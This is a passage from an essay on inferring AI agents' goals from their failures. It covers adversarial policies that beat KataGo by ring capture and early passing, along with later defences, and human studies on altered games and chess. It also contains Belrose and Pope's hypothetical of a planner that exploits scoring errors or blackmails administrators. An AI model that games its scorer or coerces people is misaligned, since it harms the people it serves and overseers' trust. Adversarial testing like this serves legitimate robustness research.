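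A better version of the mouse experiment would need an agent that can use what it sees in more than one way. Researchers could train it in mazes with several objects and a cue indicating which one to fetch. They could then look for an internal state that, when edited, switches the agent from one object to another while probes still decode the correct position of each. If they also blocked the usual route to the new object after the edit, an agent with a new goal should find another way there.

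Such an experiment would need controls, because an edit can also unintentionally activate a related feature, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) points out. Random edits of the same size should not send the agent to the new object, and an edit meant for a third object should send it to that object.

Brown and Young's agents would be good candidates for a similar test, since their preferences are already documented. If editing one state raised the scores of crosses of every colour, anywhere in the maze, while the network still distinguished crosses from rings, the change would be hard to explain as a mistake about what the agent was seeing.

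## KataGo, a Go program with an explicit objective that amateurs can beat

Programmers wrote a goal into the Go program KataGo, so researchers don't have to search for one as they did in the maze and Sokoban networks. KataGo looks ahead for moves that lead to a win, and ordinary code determines who has won a finished game. It plays far better than any human, yet it loses to an opponent that beginners can beat.

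In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. At the end, players score one point for each place they occupy or surround, and White gets a few extra points for moving second.

### How KataGo chooses a move

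Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes a neural network with several outputs, called heads. Given a position, the policy head assigns each legal move a probability of being a good choice, and the value head estimates the chance of winning. A search then builds a tree of possible continuations, adding about one position with each visit. Starting from the current position, it keeps following the move c with the highest

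V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c)),

where V(c) is the average value of the positions examined so far after that move, P(c) is the policy head's probability, N(c) is the number of visits the move has had, and N is the number for all the available moves together. On the opponent's turns, the search favours moves that look bad for KataGo. When it reaches a new position, the value head evaluates it, which changes the averages of all the moves that led there.

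Suppose values run from 0 to 1 and the search has made 100 visits. A move with an average value of 0.60, a probability of 0.4 and 60 visits gets a bonus of 0.07, for a total of 0.67. A move with an average of 0.55, a probability of 0.2 and 9 visits gets a bonus of 0.22, for a total of 0.77, so the search tries it next even though its average is slightly lower. The bonus shrinks as the move gets more visits, and the search keeps favouring the move only if its average improves. KataGo usually plays the move with the most visits.

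If a line of play reaches the end of the game, the code scores the board and uses the real result instead of an estimate. Shah's minimax player does the same in tic-tac-toe, but a game of Go can last hundreds of moves, so KataGo has to rely on the value head for most of the game. KataGo played millions of games against itself, and training on them adjusted the value head to predict the winner and the policy head to predict the moves that the search preferred.

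The win condition is a represented goal by the definition used so far, since changing it would redirect the program. If a programmer swapped wins and losses throughout the search, KataGo would search for ways to lose. It would probably do this less skilfully, because the policy head would still assign high probability to strong moves.

### An opponent that beats KataGo and loses to beginners

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second Go program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary's search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones, using about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It could change KataGo's input only by placing stones or passing, like any other player.

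KataGo lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games to the adversary when it used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate it is much stronger than the best human players. It lost 82 per cent of 50 games with a million visits per move, and 72 per cent of another 50 with ten million, a search that takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet a member of the team who was new to Go beat the adversary twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the adversary ranked as a novice on a public server where it played over 2,300 games.

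The adversary wins by setting up a small group of stones and luring KataGo into surrounding it with a ring. The adversary then surrounds and captures the ring. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring at any time until move 189, using moves that someone who had played for a few months might find. In most games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before it lost the ring, often until one move before.

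Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, learned the method from records of these games. Without help from a computer, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the same server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage could expect to beat anyone.

### A false estimate of who is winning

When KataGo ignores an easy move that would save its ring and the game, it already estimates that it is almost certain to win, so defending the ring seems to gain nothing. That estimate, rather than indifference to losing, may be why it ignores the move.

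Wang and colleagues tested this by editing positions. In one position from a real game, they changed the colour of a single stone so that the doomed ring no longer closed. The edit altered the score by at most one point and did not affect who was winning, which groups would survive or the best next moves. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. This works as a repair test because the objective stayed the same and the misjudgement disappeared once the ring was broken.

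Wu offered an explanation in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly passes information between neighbouring points. One simple way to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone. This works for a line of stones, even one with branches. But around a ring the totals can keep circulating, so the network counts the same liberties two or three times and a group in danger looks safe. Wu was more than 70 per cent confident that this was roughly right, and estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than 1 in 1,000 games. Training therefore did little to push the network towards a better method.

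KataGo also receives liberty counts from ordinary code, so if Wu is right, the error must arise in further counting that the network does itself. That would be a perceptual failure, even though every stone is visible. If the network instead has the right number of liberties but wrongly predicts that the ring will survive, it is a model failure. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity with and without a closed ring and found sharp differences in a few channels well past the middle of the network, but this does not settle which kind of failure it is.

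More search can correct the estimate if the capture is near enough. The researchers chose ten positions from games KataGo lost in which it still had a winning move. KataGo had missed the winning move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but found it in eight with 500,000. An adversary trained against stronger searches set traps that took longer to close. It beat KataGo at a million visits, and in five positions from those games KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion. When a line of play stops before the capture, the search has to use the estimate from the value head, which still rates the ring as safe.

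### Passing too early

Before they discovered the ring attack, Wang and colleagues found another way to beat KataGo when it played without search. The adversary secured one corner and left scattered stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. A game of Go ends when both players pass, so when KataGo passed, the adversary passed too and won on points.

Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, giving KataGo the win. The match rules had no such step. The code removed stray stones only from areas that an algorithm could prove safe, and an empty area touching stones of both colours counted for neither player. Some observers therefore suspected that KataGo was playing by human conventions. If so, its goal differed slightly from the one the researchers scored, and it passed at a sensible time.

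Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play, and that the network receives the scoring rules as part of its input. The rules they used were also the most common in its training, although Wu's estimates of their share range from a few per cent to 20 per cent. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move it predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, when it was about to lose by 86. That prediction might have been reasonable under human scoring, so it doesn't rule out the observers' explanation.

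The effect of search is better evidence of KataGo's goal. Since two passes end the game, a search only two moves ahead can reach a finished game, which the code scores under the official rules. With 8 visits per move, KataGo lost 15 per cent of games to the standard adversary and 88 per cent to a version that predicted KataGo's search more accurately. With 32 visits or more, the attack no longer worked. So KataGo with search aims to win under the official rules.

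Without search, KataGo chooses moves directly from its policy head and never checks the score. The dispute about its goal is then about a trained network with no explicit objective. As with Fodor's frog, there may be no exact answer to whether the network was pursuing a win under one set of rules or the other.

The researchers also fixed the fault by hand, forbidding KataGo to pass while it still had moves outside its own provably safe territory. The passing trick then failed every time, but the fix created a new weakness. In standoffs where whoever moves first loses stones, KataGo could no longer pass and had to make the losing move.

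### Defences against the ring attack

From December 2022, Wu had 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games start from positions with dangerous rings. Within months the original adversary was winning almost no games against the new networks. Wang and colleagues then gave the adversary more training, and it won 47 per cent of games against a May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

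In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks from this programme and two other defences. For one, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. For the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. They trained new attackers against each defence. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives some of the results for the December 2023 network.

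| Defence | Visits per move | Games won by a new ring attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer result counts against part of Wu's explanation, because a transformer should not have this weakness if it came only from passing information between neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only against itself may never explore ring positions. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a program that combines convolutional layers with a transformer. According to Tseng and colleagues, this hybrid handles ring positions better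 but still misjudges some.

Defending against a known attack took fairly little computing. In the nine-round experiment, the defender learned to beat each attacker more than 95 per cent of the time with a modest amount of search, and finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. But the defender did not learn the general lesson that a novice could pick up from a short explanation. A separately trained attacker beat the final defender in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, though in only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits.

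Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use rings. It beat the December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. A rule against repeating earlier positions then prevented KataGo from recapturing.

Wu's retraining changed KataGo's network but not the win condition in its code. That was enough to take KataGo from almost always losing to the original adversary to almost always beating it, so the absence of a goal is unlikely to explain the earlier defeats.

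### The same network with and without its objective

KataGo shows that an agent can be severely brittle and still have an explicit objective, but it doesn't show that the Breakout or CoinRun agents have one. Programmers wrote KataGo's search and its win condition, whereas those agents had only a network and a reward during training. The Sokoban network shows that training can produce something like planning, but researchers who looked for goals in the Craftax agent found only reflexes that they could partly retarget.

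KataGo also partly supports the sceptic's view. Wang and colleagues estimate that its policy head alone, which selects moves without using the win condition, plays at the level of a weak professional. The policy head's training depended on a search that did use the win condition, but very skilful play evidently doesn't require an explicit objective at the time of playing.

Because KataGo can play with or without search, we can calculate how much a failure reveals, this time with measured numbers. Against the ring attack, the unpatched program lost all 1,000 games without search and 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games with 4,096 visits. Suppose a tester doesn't know which version is playing, considers both equally likely, and sees it lose:

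P(search | loss) = (0.5 × 0.973) / (0.5 × 0.973 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.49.

The tester has learned almost nothing from the loss about whether an explicit objective controls the moves. Even if the searching version used ten million visits and lost only 72 per cent of the time, the probability that the tester had faced it would be 0.42, starting from even odds. A single win would be strong evidence for the searching version, since the other version never won.

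These figures apply to an opponent trained specifically to make KataGo fail. Raising a paddle in Breakout is a much less targeted change, so an agent with a goal might be more likely to cope with it.

### Does KataGo pursue the objective in its code?

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* raises a different objection, that a system can contain an explicit objective without pursuing it in any broader sense. Belrose (who also worked on the KataGo attacks) and Pope illustrate this with their hospital planner. A language model proposes plans, and the planner picks the one with the lowest estimated risk of a malpractice suit.

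According to Belrose and Pope, what the planner does depends just as much on the plans the language model tends to propose. They compare the scores to evidence that updates a prior belief about which plan to choose. If the planner had more plans to choose from, they expect it would exploit mistakes in the scoring rather than find inventive ways of avoiding lawsuits, such as blackmailing the administrators into cancelling all surgery. They accept that real systems would search in a more sophisticated way, but expect the same result.

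KataGo resembles the hospital planner quite closely. Its policy head proposes moves, its value head scores the resulting positions, and its search selects moves with good scores. When KataGo has a doomed ring of stones and the value head still estimates a 99 per cent chance of winning, that estimate is the kind of mistake Belrose and Pope have in mind. In such positions, we can predict KataGo's moves better by assuming that it seeks high estimates than by assuming that it seeks to win.

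KataGo's losses to the adversary fell from 97 to 82 and then 72 per cent as the search grew. If the comparison held in general, more search should instead have made KataGo exploit the errors of its value head more and play worse. Some of the fall may be because the adversary predicted a deeper search less accurately, or because KataGo formed fewer rings. But neither explanation applies to the ten fixed positions, where KataGo found eight of the winning moves when it searched more.

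The hospital planner scores a description of each plan without testing what would happen if the staff followed it, whereas KataGo's search plays its plans out on the board, evaluates the positions that follow and, if it gets far enough, receives the official result. Self-play also trained the value head on the results of games in which KataGo's own search chose the moves. This would tend to correct the value head's mistakes that the search often exploited and leave those it seldom met, which may be why it took another program to find the weakness with rings.

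The objection therefore has limited force against KataGo. We can predict its play against professionals and other programs in countless new positions by assuming that it tries to win, and the rings are an exception. A reductionist about goals can accept that description too. But KataGo pursues its objective this well because real results keep correcting its estimates, and a network that developed its own objective during training might have no similar correction. The Sokoban network, for example, favours routes with strong activations even though those activations ignore the cost of each step. The hospital planner may be a better comparison for such a system than KataGo.

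## People playing altered games

KataGo's objective is in its code, and people can state theirs. Someone who accepts a dollar to finish a video game as quickly as possible has that goal, at least while playing. If such people also do badly after a change that leaves the task intact, then doing badly is weak evidence that an agent lacks a goal. Sceptics can cite a large experiment to reply that people cope far better than agents do.

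### Hiding what players already know

For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a small platform game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink enemy, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They then redrew the game several times, each time hiding a different kind of familiar cue. The layout, the shortest route and the reward stayed the same. A separate group of 120 people played each version. The researchers told them to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible, but not what finishing required.

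| What the researchers changed | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replaced objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space had the same texture as platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects had misleading pictures, such as a coin for the enemy | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space had a texture, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
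| Extra blocks everywhere hid which ones were objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

Players also needed about 3 minutes when the researchers reversed the arrow keys or turned the picture on its side, so that things fell sideways. The last version was probably harder than the 20-minute average suggests. Many people gave up before finishing it, and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25.

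In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but in the version with plain blocks only 42 of the 120 players did. The players could see the blocks and still wanted to finish, but they couldn't predict that one block would open another, so this was a model failure.

None of these players had practised on the original version, so their situation differed somewhat from that of a trained agent whose game changes. They had lost the use of knowledge from ordinary life and other games. That also explains why redrawing the game slowed people but not a reinforcement learning agent. The full game was too hard for any agent the researchers tried, so they used a smaller one. People finished it in about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 after the researchers redrew it. The agent, which was programmed with a form of curiosity to make it explore, needed about 4 million actions for either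 version. Hiding what the objects were, which blocks were objects or where the figure could walk made no significant difference to the agent. Only making similar things look different slowed it down, and it then needed nearly twice as many actions.

The agent learned each version of the game from scratch, so it had no earlier knowledge for the changes to disrupt. Its results therefore don't show that it was more robust than the people.

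In another of their games, Dubey and colleagues hid rewards in empty parts of a screen that showed a robot and a princess. The 30 people who played assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. Researchers usually judge agents by reward, and by that measure these people did worse than a program that moved at random, which collected almost four times as much. But they were competently pursuing an outcome that games usually reward, much as CoinRun agents run to the end of the level. Nobody had told them about the hidden rewards, so we can't tell from their scores whether they would have wanted those rewards.

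### Fifteen Atari games after a change

The sceptic's best evidence is the 15-game comparison by Blüml and colleagues. Most of the changes made the games easier or only changed how they looked, which avoids a common objection to perturbation tests, that the altered game may simply be harder. The analysis covered 128 people, each of whom played one game. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and an altered version for 15. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames and got no further training on the altered ones.

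The table gives average scores before and after each change for people and for three of the six types of pixel agent. DQN is an older method that estimates the future reward of each possible action.

| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amidar: player looks like a paint roller | 115 → 360 | 867 → 71 | 1,052 → 271 | 1,215 → 205 |
| Asterix: player becomes Obelix | 1,358 → 20,384 | 10,212 → 3,812 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 |
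| Bank Heist: police cars replace two banks | 269 → 242 | 1,064 → 0 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 |
| Bowling: only the top two pins | 110 → 192 | 34 → 41 | 67 → 80 | 45 → 62 |
| Boxing: player is red | −3 → −1 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway: cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
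| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Pong: idle opponent | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| River Raid: restricted firing | 2,407 → 13,223 | 14,030 → 757 | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
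| Space Invaders: bunkers moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Star Gunner: mountains removed | 2,436 → 2,937 | 59,269 → 50,838 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 |

People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the least affected pixel agent, lost more than half its performance in 10. Agents that receive a list of objects instead of a picture were hardly affected by changes of colour, but most of them still failed when the game itself worked differently. The best object-based agents, which choose their moves with decision trees, lost less than 30 per cent of their performance in 9 games.

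In Freeway, the PPO agent kept its tendency to cross the road, but whether it crossed depended on where the cars had stopped. The player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic, which is very easy once the cars stand still. People then doubled their score, while DQN's chicken never got across, which seems to support the sceptic especially well. But in another version the cars stop at the edge, and there the PPO agent scored 39, better than in normal traffic, while IMPALA fell to 11. Perhaps the PPO agent had learned to wait for a nearby car to pass, which a stationary car never does.

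In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a baby kangaroo but can also earn points by punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues note that agents put fighting ahead of the rescue. With the monkeys removed, an agent whose goal was to fight would have nothing to do, and neither would one that punched whatever came near by reflex. People had an advantage because they read a description of the game's objective before they played. The sample page for Freeway also includes the change, "All cars are stopped", although the consent form refers to unknown changes.

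Some of the contrast comes from the design of the study. The researchers picked changes that made most agents do worse and that they expected people to handle. People always played the altered version last, after almost half an hour of practice. They were also beginners, so their scores had little room to fall. In Ms. Pac-Man they averaged 997 points, compared with 6,952 for the professional testers in an earlier study.

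The way the study measures change can also make people look better than they were. If M and R are the scores of the player and of random play in the original game, and M′ and R′ are the same scores in the altered one, the change in performance is

C = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|.

In Boxing, people averaged −2.75 before the change and −0.93 after it, while random play scored 1.50 and 1.06. This is a 53 per cent improvement under the formula, although people did worse than random play both times.

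The contrast is still large after all these allowances. Half an hour of practice might explain some of the human improvement in Kangaroo, but it doesn't explain why an agent that had averaged 13,525 points then earned none.

Ms. Pac-Man is the clearest exception to the human pattern. The player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts, and the altered game used a new maze. By the formula above, people lost 37 per cent of their performance, while the agents tested on this game lost between 67 and 98 per cent. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players were tired, since their scores had begun to fall before the change, or that they had learned a safe route that did not work in the new maze. People explain the failures of brittle agents in the second way too, but nobody would conclude that these players had never wanted to eat the dots.

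### Experts who miss a shorter solution

Unlike the Atari researchers, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet checked whether the people who did worse had the knowledge to do better. In *Inflexibility of Experts*, they showed strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was the smothered mate, a famous five-move pattern in which the attacker gives up the queen so that an enemy piece blocks the king's escape. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. The researchers asked for the shortest win and set no time limit.

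All the grandmasters found the three-move win, compared with 50 per cent of the international masters, 18 per cent of the masters and none of the candidate masters, the lowest of the four ranks. The researchers then moved one bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Everyone who had missed the three-move win now found it.

In this repair test on people, removing the familiar solution restored their performance, so they had the necessary knowledge and skill when they failed. They also had the goal, since their thinking aloud showed that all of them looked for something shorter after spotting the smothered mate. They gave up after about 8 or 9 seconds. The masters' measured failure rate was 82 per cent, close to the 80 per cent assumed for an agent with the goal in the earlier invented example of how much a failure should count.

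To measure the effect, Bilalić and colleagues gave weaker players only the position without the smothered mate. Masters whose position had both solutions did about as well (18 per cent) as players three standard deviations weaker whose position had one (13 per cent). A player that much weaker would normally have no chance against a master in a game.

The same thing happens to people with no special expertise. In an experiment by the psychologist Abraham Luchins, which Bilalić and colleagues review, people measured out amounts of water using jugs. The first five problems all had the same long solution. The next two also had a short solution, but over 80 per cent of people kept using the long one. Only the short method could solve the following problem, and 64 per cent of people failed it, compared with 5 per cent of those who had not done the first five problems. Like Gamrian and Goldberg's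 retrained Breakout network, the people who had done those five problems would have done better without their earlier training.

When researchers changed the rules of the card game bridge, deep structural changes hurt experts' play more than novices', though the experts still played better. The beginners in the Atari study may therefore have coped well partly because they had few habits to unlearn.

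### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when it has to use that knowledge. Someone can therefore know how to do something and still fail to do it. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction for language. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", and people who know the grammar of a sentence can still fail to understand it if it has too many nested clauses to hold in memory.

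Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who compare humans with machines should distinguish performance from competence, as psychologists already do with infants and animals. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that things fall. They stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall.

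Firestone has three recommendations, with an example of how each has changed the interpretation of an apparent difference in vision:

- Give the machine human limits. Tiny alterations to a picture can make a network call a cat a dog while people see no change. When researchers passed the pictures through a model of the human retina first, the alterations that still fooled the networks gave the cat visibly doglike features, and people who saw the pictures briefly made the same mistake.
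- Give people the machine's limits. Some networks label patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. But these networks have to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such a list agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
- Give each a task that suits it. People recognise an object from a small patch of a picture until the patch shrinks past a certain point, and then they suddenly fail. Networks seemed to decline gradually, but only because the patches were ones that suited people. With patches that suited the networks, they failed suddenly too.

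One could use the distinction to excuse any failure by supposing a hidden competence. Firestone answers that failure is stronger evidence of a missing ability once a fair test has removed the likely obstacles. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English words, so researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim sign language instead. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which is much better evidence than a chimpanzee's silence. In Firestone's similar example for machines, nine image-recognition networks did little or no better than chance at judging whether two simple shapes were the same. People needed six examples for one such problem, while the best network was still at chance after a million.

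Firestone writes about knowledge, mostly in vision, but the argument also applies to goals. A failure is better evidence about an agent's goals once the tester has ruled out the other three links as its cause.

The comparison also depends on which humans the machine has to match. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other creatures against an inflated picture of human ability, and argues in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that this bias threatens comparisons with neural networks. Chess players also overestimate one another. When Bilalić and colleagues showed 12 experts both solutions and asked how many other players would find the shorter one, they guessed 74 per cent of masters and 59 per cent of candidate masters, but only 18 per cent of masters and no candidate masters found it.

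### Recovering, noticing and saying

A sceptic can accept that people fail in altered games but point out that they usually recover within minutes, notice that something is wrong, and can say what they were trying to do.

In the platform game, recovery is good evidence of a goal. The game gave its only reward at the end, and players had to restart each time they died. Those who finished the hardest version died about 40 times on average and kept looking for a way through. Habits that the game had rewarded can't explain this, because it had not yet rewarded anything. The players were persistent in Nagel's sense, and an observer could have seen this while they were still failing.

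How fast people recover depends on what there is to learn. Dubey and colleagues found that when only the empty space was disguised, players were slow at first and sped up once they knew which textures they could stand on. When no two platforms looked alike, players were no less keen to finish, but they stayed slow to the end because nothing they learned about one platform helped with the next.

People do notice when a familiar idea leads to disaster. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested players on positions in which the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided it. The sample was small, with 17 experts and 17 novices according to Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, but the result suggests that these players cared where the move led and were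 not just repeating a pattern. When the familiar move was merely second best, nothing went wrong to alert them, and they tended to miss the better one.

An agent has fewer ways than a person to notice that its play has stopped working. A trained policy normally doesn't receive the reward, and if its network misreads the screen, it may have no other sign of failure.

People's accounts of themselves are less reliable than they seem. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, recorded the eye movements of expert players who believed they were looking for alternatives to their first idea. The players' attention kept going to whatever fitted that idea. Although they were presumably right about what they wanted, they misjudged what they were doing to get it.

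Even so, a person's statement is evidence of a goal whether or not the person succeeds, and game-playing agents provide no comparable evidence. We can therefore be more confident that the chess players had a goal. But the lack of a statement doesn't make an agent's failure stronger evidence against a goal, just as it doesn't for infants and rats, who can't tell us what they want either.

### Testing agents that cannot learn

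The agents in the Atari comparison could not learn from their mistakes during the test. Researchers usually freeze an agent's weights before testing it, and these agents received only the last four frames of play, so nothing that went wrong in one game could affect the next. People keep learning as they play. Someone who puts on prism glasses, which shift the whole view to one side, reaches past a cup at first but improves with practice, and a test of a single reach would miss that improvement.

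It is hard to say how much of the human advantage came from learning during the test. Blüml and colleagues dropped the best and worst quarters of each person's games from the 15 minutes, to reduce the effect of unusual scores, and averaged the rest. If people fumbled mainly in their first few games, the averages would leave out much of the fumbling. It would be fairer to compare a frozen agent's scores with those from each person's first altered game, although people also learn within a game.

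Letting the agents learn for the same 15 minutes would probably not have helped them much. At 60 frames a second, that is 54,000 frames, compared with the 200 million they had trained on, which would take a person 39 days of continuous play. Gamrian and Goldberg's Breakout network was still struggling with a rectangle in the background after retraining for 60 million frames. Freezing the weights guarantees that an agent cannot recover, but with these learning methods most of the gap would remain even if the weights could change. A sceptic can fairly say that such agents learn far more slowly than people, but that is a limit on their ability, and they can still have the same goals as faster learners.

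In a fairer comparison, researchers would tell both the people and the agents about the change, or tell neither, and would have some people play the altered version first. They would include people with long practice at one version of one game, since they are the closest human equivalent of an agent trained on 200 million frames. Blüml and colleagues left out professional players because they might be good at any new game, so nobody in the study had deeply ingrained habits. The agents would need either to keep learning or to have a memory that lasts between attempts, and the researchers would report every attempt by people and agents in order.

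Recovery alone would still not show that an agent has a goal. If someone corrected a lookup table after every loss, the table would eventually play the altered game well, and ordinary reinforcement learning could also retrain a reflex policy. The attempts that matter most are therefore those the agent makes before it has earned any reward in the altered game. Experiments on habits in rats rely on the same principle. Suppose a Freeway agent with a memory waits for a stopped car to pass, then gives up waiting and steps forward before it has scored a point. It would seem to be changing its method to get across. If it started crossing only after a few lucky crossings had earned it points, it might just have learned a new reflex.

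## The digger wasp and its repeated inspection

People drew conclusions about purpose from animals' failures long before anyone altered a video game. The best-known case is the digger wasp, which hunts insects to feed its young. A female digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it to the entrance. She leaves it there, goes down alone for a few seconds, then comes up and pulls it in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is underground, she brings it back to the entrance and goes down alone again. In the usual telling, an observer can make her repeat this inspection indefinitely, which is supposed to show that her apparently purposeful behaviour is a mindless routine.

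Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its source and found that the results had been mixed from the start. Sphex is the genus of digger wasp in the original experiment.

### From Fabre to "sphexish"

The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre described the experiment in 1879. He moved one wasp's cricket about forty times and gave up before the wasp changed its behaviour. Every other wasp he tried in that colony behaved the same way. In a second colony, a wasp dragged its cricket straight in after two or three trials, and its neighbours did the same sooner or later. In a third place, the wasps repeated the inspection every time.

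Fabre concluded that most of the wasps were stubborn and a minority were clever, although he gave results for this species from only three places. He rejected evolution and believed that God had given each species fixed instincts that work perfectly in natural conditions and fail in artificial ones. *More Hunting Wasps* also describes a wasp of another genus, Tachytes, that kept going down alone however often Fabre moved its prey.

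In 1931 H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells retold the story in *The Science of Life*, comparing the wasp's actions to cog-wheels that set one another going. The same paragraph reported that two American entomologists, George and Elizabeth Peckham, had repeated the experiment and seen a wasp drag its prey straight in after they had moved it several times. The engineer Dean Wooldridge listed this book among his references in *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963). His version kept the forty repetitions but left out Fabre's name and the Peckhams' result. He compared the wasp's behaviour to a computer's subroutines as part of an argument that mechanical processes can produce intelligence, including human intelligence.

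Daniel Dennett quoted Wooldridge's version in 1973 as an example of behaviour with a purely mechanistic explanation. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted it in a magazine column in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish". According to Philosophy Now's *Wasps on Autopilot*, Hofstadter used it to mean repetitive, unimaginative behaviour. Dennett used the word in *Elbow Room* (1984) to express a worry about free will, that people might be sphexish too, only less obviously.

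Fabre had used the wasp to separate instinct from reason, whereas Wooldridge used it to argue that reason is mechanical too. Keijzer suggests that the story lasted partly because it suited both sides, so neither had much reason to check it. In 2003 one author wrote that "all Sphex wasps can be caught out". In 2007 two others noted doubts about the wasp's rigidity in a footnote but kept the example. NC State University still teaches, in its *Case Study*, that the wasp's behaviour is "highly rigid and stereotypic", though Keijzer says in a talk that people now tend to tell the story more critically.

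### What observers counted

Several biologists repeated Fabre's experiment, including Gerard Baerends, who studied digger wasps in the 1930s, Walter Teschner, who studied them in the 1950s, and Jane Brockmann, who published her study in 1985. The table gives their results as Keijzer reports them. A wasp "broke out" if it took the prey into the burrow without first going in alone.

| Observer | Wasps | Result |
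| --- | --- | --- |
| Fabre | Yellow-winged Sphex, first colony | None broke out; one repeated the visit about 40 times |
| Fabre | Yellow-winged Sphex, second colony | First wasp broke out after 2 or 3 trials, others sooner or later |
| The Peckhams | One Sphex ichneumoneus | Broke out after 4, 4 and 7 visits on different days |
| Baerends | Ammophila adriaansei | Broke out after up to 20 visits |
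| Teschner | Ammophila sabulosa | Broke out after 3 or 4 visits at most |
| Teschner | One Podalonia affinis | Did not break out; repeated the visit 15 times, then came up and grabbed the prey before Teschner could move it |
| Brockmann | 31 Sphex ichneumoneus | 12 repeated the visit in all 15 trials; 10 broke out |

Brockmann put the prey in 15 different positions, in random order, between 2 and 8 centimetres from the entrance. Thirty-nine per cent of the wasps behaved as the story says, at least for 15 trials. Of the wasps that neither completed the trials nor broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for their prey and four stopped for other reasons. The Encyclopedia of Life nevertheless attributes the endless loop to this species.

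The Peckhams' wasp departed from its routine on each of the three days they tested it, which suggests that the sequence isn't completely fixed. But it took seven visits to do so on the last day and only four on the first, so it doesn't seem to have learned anything that lasted overnight.

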